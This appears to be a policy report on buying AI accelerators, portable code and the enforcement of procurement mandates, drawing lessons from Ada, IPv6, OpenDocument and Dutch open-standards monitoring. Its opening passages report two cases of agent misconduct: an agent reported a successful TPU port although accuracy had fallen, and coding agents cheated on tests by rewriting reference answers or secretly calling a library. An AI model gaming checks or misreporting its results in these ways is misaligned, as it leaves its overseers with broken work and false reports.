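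Of the 70 attempts along the way, 53 failed, and about half of the failures produced no error message. In the most worrying case, the agent moved a project to four TPU chips and reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.5% to 84.9%. Training normally limits the size of each correction to the model. On the GPU, the program applied that limit once, to the combined correction, but on the TPUs each chip applied it separately before the results were combined. The same project did not have this problem on one chip, so a buyer should test a translated program on as many chips as it will use.

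Moving software to another make of chip can be worth the trouble. One training job ran 1.86 times as fast on TPUs, using the new PyTorch back end TorchTPU, as on an Nvidia L4, and cost 25% less. The L4 is a small, older GPU, so this is weak evidence of how TPUs compare with Nvidia's current top models.

Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, said that one engineer connected Claude to a rack of AMD's MI355X chips, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, Brown said that the speed of Anthropic's leading model on the rack climbed throughout the weekend. Anthropic sells Claude, and its deal with AMD included up to $5 billion of investment, so it had reason to present the result favourably. But it also committed to deploying up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD says that the two companies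 will use Claude to improve AMD's software.

Writing a kernel has become easy, but establishing that it is correct and fast still takes work. Each agent needs a GPU to test its code, and Shan and colleagues found that this had worsened AMD's shortage of test machines. They also reported that AMD's engineers had to stop agents from cheating, for example by rewriting the reference answer or secretly calling a ready-made library.

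### Does cheap translation replace a common interface?

The research centre in the earlier examples stayed with Nvidia because switching would have cost $8 million and saved only $6 million. Of that $8 million, $4 million was for engineers to adapt and retest its programs. If agents cut the engineering cost to $1 million, switching would cost $5 million in total and the centre should switch. Nvidia would then have to lower its price from $30,000 to $29,000 a chip to keep the order. However fast agents write code, the remaining costs, for running two machines side by side and for lost research time, fall only if the centre can quickly confirm that the new programs are correct.

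A centre might decide that it no longer needs a common interface, because it could write everything in CUDA, which programmers know best and AI models handle best, and have an agent translate the code whenever another chip is cheaper. This would work for many programs. Nvidia's licence bans translating compiled output, but the ban doesn't cover the customer's own source code.

However, the centre would then have to maintain a separate version for each make of chip, which Kokkos or SYCL would largely avoid. A shared layer also reduces the number of translations an agent might have to make. If four chip makers each have their own interface, there are 12 possible translations from one to another, but only four from those interfaces to a shared layer. The main argument against moving to a shared layer used to be the tedious work involved, which an agent can now do.

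Translation also can't help where the source code is unavailable, as with many commercial packages and Nvidia's closed libraries. And Nvidia can use the same agents to add features to CUDA faster than rivals can copy them.

Now that translating code takes less work, buyers have less reason to require a particular interface such as SYCL, and can more easily require a result, as the model requirement does. A few years ago, meeting such a condition might have cost each bidder millions in engineering, and many would not have bid. Now a bidder can have an agent convert most of the code and spend its own effort on checking and tuning. More bidders can comply, so the buyer risks less by making the condition pass/fail.

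The buyer has to supply good tests, and many programs don't have any. Of the 148 research projects that Sun and colleagues collected, only seven came with their own tests. A laboratory that wants to be able to change suppliers could start by recording correct answers from its current machine, the accuracy it needs and the time each run takes. Those records would help it check an agent's work, compare bids and challenge a supplier's claim that only one chip will do.

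Trying a coding agent on its own programs would also help an agency in a legal dispute. When GAO let the Air Force insist on two brands of database, it relied partly on an estimate of conversion costs. An agency that wants to insist on CUDA today will have trouble defending such an estimate if it hasn't tried an agent on its own code. A trial on a few important programs, using rented AMD chips, might take some weeks and cost far less than the purchase. It would give the agency a second bidder if it succeeds, or evidence for buying from Nvidia alone if it fails.

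## Waivers, deadlines and monitoring after the rule is made

A research centre that wants portable software can require it in its own tender and test the result, but a government that wants the same from hundreds of public bodies has to make a rule and rely on their buyers to follow it. A hospital's buyer may need a machine by March, while the benefit of portability goes mostly to whoever buys the next one. Whether the rule works therefore depends heavily on how easily buyers can get a waiver, which is official permission to buy something that doesn't meet a requirement, and on whether anyone would notice if they bought such a product without asking.

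### Who grants exceptions and who checks

American agencies that buy networked equipment must ask for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, unless the agency's chief information officer waives the requirement. The Department of Commerce applies this rule to all its new networked products and services. The chief information officer understands the equipment but also has to get systems running on time, which is a reason to grant waivers. A central office would be stricter and more consistent, but it would know less about each purchase and might take months to decide.

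A buyer can also ignore the rule without asking anyone. Whether this pays depends on

*expected cost of ignoring the rule = chance of a check × penalty*

Suppose compliance would cost the research centre $1 million and auditors examine one purchase in ten. Compliance would then be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded $10 million. That is a third of the centre's $30 million order, and a government is unlikely to take that much from its own scientists. If reviewers check every tender before publication, a delay until the buyer corrects the text is enough of a penalty. This takes more reviewers, although a government could limit the checks to large purchases.

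### Ada: a sound standard that the market passed by

In the 1970s the US Defense Department counted at least 450 programming languages and dialects in its software. It held an international competition to design a common one, which it named Ada. A 1983 directive required Ada in new mission-critical systems from 1984. In 1990 Congress extended the requirement to all the department's software from June 1991, "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption.

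Ada would have met most of the criteria for choosing an interface. It had a published standard, several companies sold compilers, and the US Department of Defense had each compiler tested before programmes could use it. By the mid-1990s Ada accounted for about a third of the code in American weapon systems, more than any other language.

Commercial programmers, however, took up C and C++. New tools and textbooks covered those languages and new graduates knew them, so a contractor that used Ada often had to pay more for compilers and train its own staff. Some programme managers applied for waivers. Others used C without a waiver and faced few consequences.

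In 1997 a National Research Council committee advised the Defense Department to keep requiring Ada only where the department was the main customer, chiefly for custom warfighting software that it would maintain itself, and to let other projects choose a language on engineering grounds. The committee also advised the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's compilers and tools, and to drop the requirement altogether if it would not fund them. The department ended the requirement that April, including for weapons.

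The committee's advice suits accelerators well. A government could require portable code in the simulation and defence programs where it is nearly the only customer, and leave the choice to the market for products like a ministry's chatbot. If it requires SYCL, it should also expect to pay for the libraries SYCL lacks, because private customers may never ask for them. Ada is still used in aircraft, railway signalling and some Nvidia firmware, where engineers choose it for its reliability.

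### IPv6: twenty years of missed deadlines

The internet's original addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the world's devices. Its successor, IPv6, has a practically unlimited supply. In 2005 the White House budget office gave agencies until June 2008 to make their network backbones use IPv6, according to FedTech's *IPv6 vs. IPv4* (2021). A second order, in 2010, set deadlines for public servers to use it, then for internal applications that communicate with those servers. A third, in November 2020, required at least 80% of networked equipment to run on IPv6 alone by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to Ashmore's memo to health department staff, *Complete Transition to IPv6 Memorandum* (2021).

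| Deadline | What agencies had to convert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Network backbones | Many agencies demonstrated IPv6 and then went on using IPv4 |
| September 2012 | Public web, email and address servers | Most agencies missed it |
| September 2014 | Internal applications that reach public servers | Many agencies still had no IPv6 website three years later |
| September 2023 | 20% of networked equipment, to IPv6 alone | The tax service was among those that missed it |
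| September 2025 | 80% of networked equipment, to IPv6 alone | No agency had announced success a month later |

GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* found that ten of the 24 major agencies had no IPv6 policies or enforcement mechanisms by April 2006. According to Computerwoche's *The sorry state of federal IPv6 support*, only 10 of 1,565 federal domains (0.6%) supported IPv6 for address lookups, email and websites in an early round of NIST's weekly tests.

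Still, a deadline can speed up adoption even when agencies miss it. Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) reported that the number of agencies using IPv6 had risen from about 11 to more than 250 in the year before the 2012 deadline. The Internet Society (2012) called the effort an amazing accomplishment, since most agencies had no plan for public IPv6 services before the 2010 order. The pace didn't last, and CircleID's *Study Finds IPv6 Adoption Still Lagging in US Federal Agencies* (2018) reported that agencies had made much progress but still had a long way to go, although hosting companies had by then made IPv6 a simple setting for a public website.

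Compliance with the 2020 order was measured on internal equipment, which outsiders can't see. FedScoop reported that an inspector general had found that the Internal Revenue Service had not completed several required steps. Its transition plan did not schedule the purchases needed to replace systems that could not be converted. HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, noted that no agency had publicly claimed to reach 80% by October 2025. An agency that had succeeded would probably have said so, though the lack of claims doesn't prove that none did.

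Public websites are easier to count. IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* found IPv6 on 27.1% of 3,990 domains in a group labelled "Federal & Other". Private use has gone further without a mandate. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reported that 50.1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, and that the average across several sources was 43%. These figures count users' connections, so they aren't directly comparable with a count of websites, but they suggest that the need for addresses drove adoption more than mandates did. Mobile networks in countries such as India, where 72% of Google's users have IPv6, had to find addresses for hundreds of millions of new phones, whereas the US Defense Department already holds well over 100 million IPv4 addresses.

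A shortage of tested products doesn't explain the delay. The two federal registries of tested IPv6 products reached 1,000 entries in July 2025, according to UNH-IOL's *NIST USGv6 Test Program Achieves Significant Milestone for IPv6-Enabled Networks* (2025). But HSToday described many systems as "capable in name only" because they could pass IPv6 traffic, while the tools for securing and monitoring it were still designed for IPv4. Some suppliers supported IPv6 only to meet the requirement, much as Microsoft had done with POSIX in Windows NT. The order also imposed no real consequences, so agencies could put other projects first.

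Agencies did much better with DNSSEC, another internet standard. It adds digital signatures to address lookups, so that a criminal can't easily send a taxpayer to a fake website. In 2008 the White House ordered agencies to adopt it by the end of 2009. In a message to colleagues, *hat tip to .gov hostmasters*, the network engineer Oberman (2008) predicted that the order would succeed because, unlike the IPv6 requirement, it allowed no waivers.

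NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* shows that on 26 February 2012, DNSSEC worked on 108 of the Commerce Department's 131 domains, while IPv6 worked fully on three. The comparison favors DNSSEC because its deadline had passed two years earlier and the IPv6 deadline was still seven months away. DNSSEC is also a smaller job that involves only the servers for address lookups, so a strict deadline is reasonable for it. Moving a laboratory's CUDA programs is more like the conversion to IPv6, with hundreds of separate pieces that belong to different people.

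### OpenDocument: how a dominant supplier can answer a mandate

Word processors once saved files in formats that only their makers fully understood, so an office with years of Word documents had good reason to keep buying Word. OpenDocument (ODF) is a vendor-neutral format for text, spreadsheets and presentations. In September 2005 Massachusetts decided to require its executive agencies to save office documents in ODF from January 2007. Microsoft Office couldn't save files in ODF at the time.

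Two months later Microsoft announced that it would submit its new format, Office Open XML, to the standards body Ecma. Ecma approved it in December 2006, and Massachusetts added it to the state's list of acceptable formats in August 2007. The international standards body ISO approved it in 2008, after a bitter dispute and a failed first vote. Agencies could then satisfy a policy on open formats by buying the next version of Office.

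The public benefited because Microsoft had to publish about 6,000 pages of specification, which helped other companies' programs read Word files. But the standard has a "strict" version and a "transitional" version that keeps many old features of Office. Office still saves in the transitional version by default, and competitors put a great deal of effort into imitating how Office displays those features.

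Nvidia could respond to a mandate in the same way. If it submitted a description of CUDA to a standards body, CUDA would satisfy any tender that required only "an open standard" as soon as that body approved it. That could be a gain if the terms let AMD implement the standard freely. To find out, a government would have to require two independent products that run the same programs, rather than rely on which body published the standard.

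Massachusetts also faced an objection about accessibility. Blind employees used screen readers that worked well with Office but badly with the programs that then supported ODF, so a rule with no exceptions would have made their jobs harder. The state turned to plug-ins that let Office save ODF files, which helped these employees but also kept them using Office.

In July 2014 the British government chose ODF for sharing editable documents and left out Microsoft's format, over the company's objections. Office could already read and write ODF, so a department could comply without a second supplier, and staff who never changed the default setting kept producing Word files. The policy benefited citizens by letting them use other software to work with government, but it gave departments no reason to buy that software themselves.

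Germany has gone further in some places. In March 2025 the council that coordinates federal and state computing resolved that ODF should become the standard for exchanging documents by 2027. The federal government's Deutschland-Stack, a catalogue of technologies for public administration, also specifies ODF. By December 2025 the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice, an open-source office suite whose own format is ODF. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of about €9 million. The remaining workplaces depend on specialist programs that work only with Word or Excel, much as libraries written for CUDA are tied to one vendor's platform.

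### The Dutch monitor: comply, or explain

The Netherlands has checked its rule on open standards every year for 15 years. Public bodies that spend at least €50,000 on computing products or services (the threshold reported by Computable) must ask for every relevant standard on an official list, which had 42 entries in 2025. A body may leave out a standard if too few suppliers offer it, if it isn't safe or reliable enough, or for another reason "of particular weight". It must record the reason and account for its compliance in its annual report.

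The latest edition, *Open standaarden bij aanbestedingen 2025* (Bosma, de Groot and Gunsing, 2026), examined 70 tenders, half from central government and half from other public bodies. Two experts decided which standards were relevant to each tender and whether the buyer had asked for them. They then sent their draft findings to the buyers and sometimes revised them after hearing back. In one case they dropped several email standards after the buyer confirmed that its system sent no email.

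Buyers should have asked for 1,080 standards across the 70 tenders and asked for 534, or 49%. The share was 51% the year before, according to Forum Standaardisatie's *Open standaarden bij aanbestedingen 2024* (2025). The table, derived from yearly averages in the latest edition, shows that the share had reached about half by 2018 and was still about half in 2025.

| Year of tender | Relevant standards per tender | Requested | Share |
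|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 2015 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 2021 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 53% |
| 2024 | 14.2 | 7.2 | 51% |
| 2025 | 15.4 | 7.6 | 49% |

Buyers now ask for eight times as many standards per tender as in 2013, so the policy has had some effect. But the number of applicable standards has also grown, partly because more purchases involve cloud services.

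A looser measure would have hidden the problem. Computable reported that 89% of tenders in 2019 asked for such standards, up from 69% two years earlier, but that year's tenders asked for only about 45% of the standards that applied to them. The monitor recently began moving a tender up one grade if the buyer refers to the official list in general terms. As a result, 15 tenders were graded "perfect" although only four asked for every relevant standard. Forum Standaardisatie, which keeps the list, tells buyers that such a reference isn't enough.

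The "explain" half of the rule hardly works. The other 66 tenders each required an explanation, and earlier editions of the monitor had recorded almost no explanations. Bosma and colleagues looked through 15 central-government annual reports for 2025. Six had nothing on the subject, and the passages in the other nine mostly described procedures. According to the monitor's summary, none gave a reason for a particular omission. The education ministry reported no deviations, although its tender in the sample had left out at least one standard that the experts considered relevant. Its report doesn't show whether the ministry disagreed with them about relevance.

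Slow adoption of open standards seems to result more from ignorance than from defiance. Forum Standaardisatie's *Monitor Open Standaarden 2025* (2025) named a lack of knowledge among buyers and suppliers as perhaps the main reason. Of the 49 bodies that answered Forum Standaardisatie's *Survey Open Standaarden 2025* (2025), 31 had a written policy on open standards or interoperability, and bodies that answer such a survey probably care more about the subject than most.

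Buyers nearly always ask for two information-security standards, ISO 27001 and 27002, because any tender that cites the government's general security rules automatically includes both. But from 2021 to 2025 they asked for ODF in fewer than a quarter of the tenders where it was relevant. A government that wanted portable AI code would therefore do well to require it in the standard contract that buyers already copy.

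The responsible Dutch state secretary, van Marum, told parliament that he was exploring reviews of projects and tenders before publication, with "weighty advice" on which standards to require (*Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*). Forum Standaardisatie already has the task of confronting bodies that fall behind, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2026). But the monitor usually appears after the buyer has signed the contract, and several buyers asked the researchers what use the verdict was to them at that point.

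### Why European buyers still choose incumbents

European procurement officials face much the same pressures as they did before politicians' many calls for digital independence in 2026. Singh and Warso (2026), in *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty*, point out that EU law already lets buyers reward quality, yet many still decide mainly on price. Authorities often lack the staff to assess anything more complicated, and they fear that other criteria will bring lawsuits. They are also locked into the products they already use, and complicated tenders favour large incumbents, which can handle the paperwork more easily.

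Singh and Warso's evidence on price comes from a 2021 report by a trade-union federation, so it may be somewhat out of date. Their employer, Open Future, also campaigns for open technology. But the explanation fits both the Dutch findings and the incentives of the official who signs the contract. An official who picks an unfamiliar supplier gets the blame if the system fails, but little credit for a competitive tender six years later.

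Accounts of the year's progress conflict. After a June conference in Munich held by Nextcloud, which sells open-source alternatives to American office clouds, Hoeffnagel (2026), in *Nextcloud Summit bewijst dat migratie naar soevereine cloud volop plaatsvindt*, wrote that organisations no longer asked whether to take more control of their digital workplace, but how. Computer Weekly's *Europe’s sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026) covered the same event and said the real test was in purchasing decisions. Both may be right, since organisations that attend such a conference are the most likely to be migrating. In November Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, judged that the EU's cloud plans still left room for American companies and that its open-source policy needed to be more binding. This is a fair description of a bill whose Article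 41 only "encourages" openness.

To make different choices easier, Singh and Warso recommend model clauses, shared experts and certificates that a small authority can rely on. They also want bidders to demonstrate, before the award, that they can transfer a system to a competitor. This would be a valuable test for accelerators because a supplier would need working software to pass it, not just a promise. Their proposal to buy from several providers, at least one of them European, would help less because two cloud companies can both run Nvidia's chips.

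### Signs that a rule is failing

A government can usually spot problems with a rule early if it tracks the right measures. The table applies this to a rule that publicly funded AI software must run on two makes of accelerator.

| Sign | What to count each year | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine waivers | Share of spending under waivers, and how many are renewals | Pay for the missing software, or narrow the rule |
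| Plans without purchases | Plans whose date has passed with nothing delivered | Withhold the payment tied to the plan |
| Support that nobody uses | Hours for which programs run on the second make | Ask users what stops them, and test the second make after each update |
| A standard that falls behind the market | Share of new private software that uses it, and features it lacks | Require the result instead of the standard, or end the rule |

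Waivers should be measured by value. If public bodies make 95 compliant purchases of $200,000 each and five purchases of $30 million each under waivers, the waivers cover only 5% of the purchases but 89% of the money.

A low waiver count can also be misleading. With Ada, some managers found it easier to ignore the rule than to apply for a waiver. GOSIP needed few formal exceptions because agencies could buy OSI products and leave them unused. Hours of use are therefore probably the most informative number in the table, and a computing centre can collect them automatically.

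### When to grant a waiver, and when to end the rule

Waivers, though unpopular with supporters of open standards, can keep a rule from forcing a buyer to accept a poor product. Suppose the research centre needs a new kind of model that depends on one chip's special hardware, and a portable version would run at half the speed. On a $30 million order, insisting on portability would waste $15 million of computing to protect a benefit worth about $4 million, so the centre should get a waiver. Allowing waivers also makes it politically easier to keep the rule strict for everyone else.

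The waiver's conditions determine whether the exception becomes permanent. The waiver should cover one purchase and only the programs that need it, so that the centre's other programs stay portable. The centre should publish its estimate of what compliance would have cost, so that rival chip makers can dispute it. It should also keep its source code and test results for the next attempt. The 2020 IPv6 order usefully requires an agency that waives the requirement to ask the supplier for a dated plan to add IPv6. An official outside the project should decide on the waiver within a few weeks, because a manager with a deadline won't wait much longer.

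A rule also needs a date on which somebody must decide whether to keep it. One reason to end a rule is that it has succeeded. The Dutch are discussing whether to take the two ISO security standards off their list, since buyers ask for them anyway and the list is already long. Another reason is that the rule has failed. GOSIP stayed in force for almost five years while agencies built their networks on TCP/IP.

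The rule's expiry date shouldn't be too close. A chip maker that needs two years to build a good compiler won't start if the rule may lapse in three, and a dominant supplier could wait for it to lapse. A term of about six years, with a public review halfway through, would leave time to earn back the investment. If the market had moved to a different interface by then, the review could change the rule to require a tested result instead of a named interface, without penalising companies that had invested in the old one.
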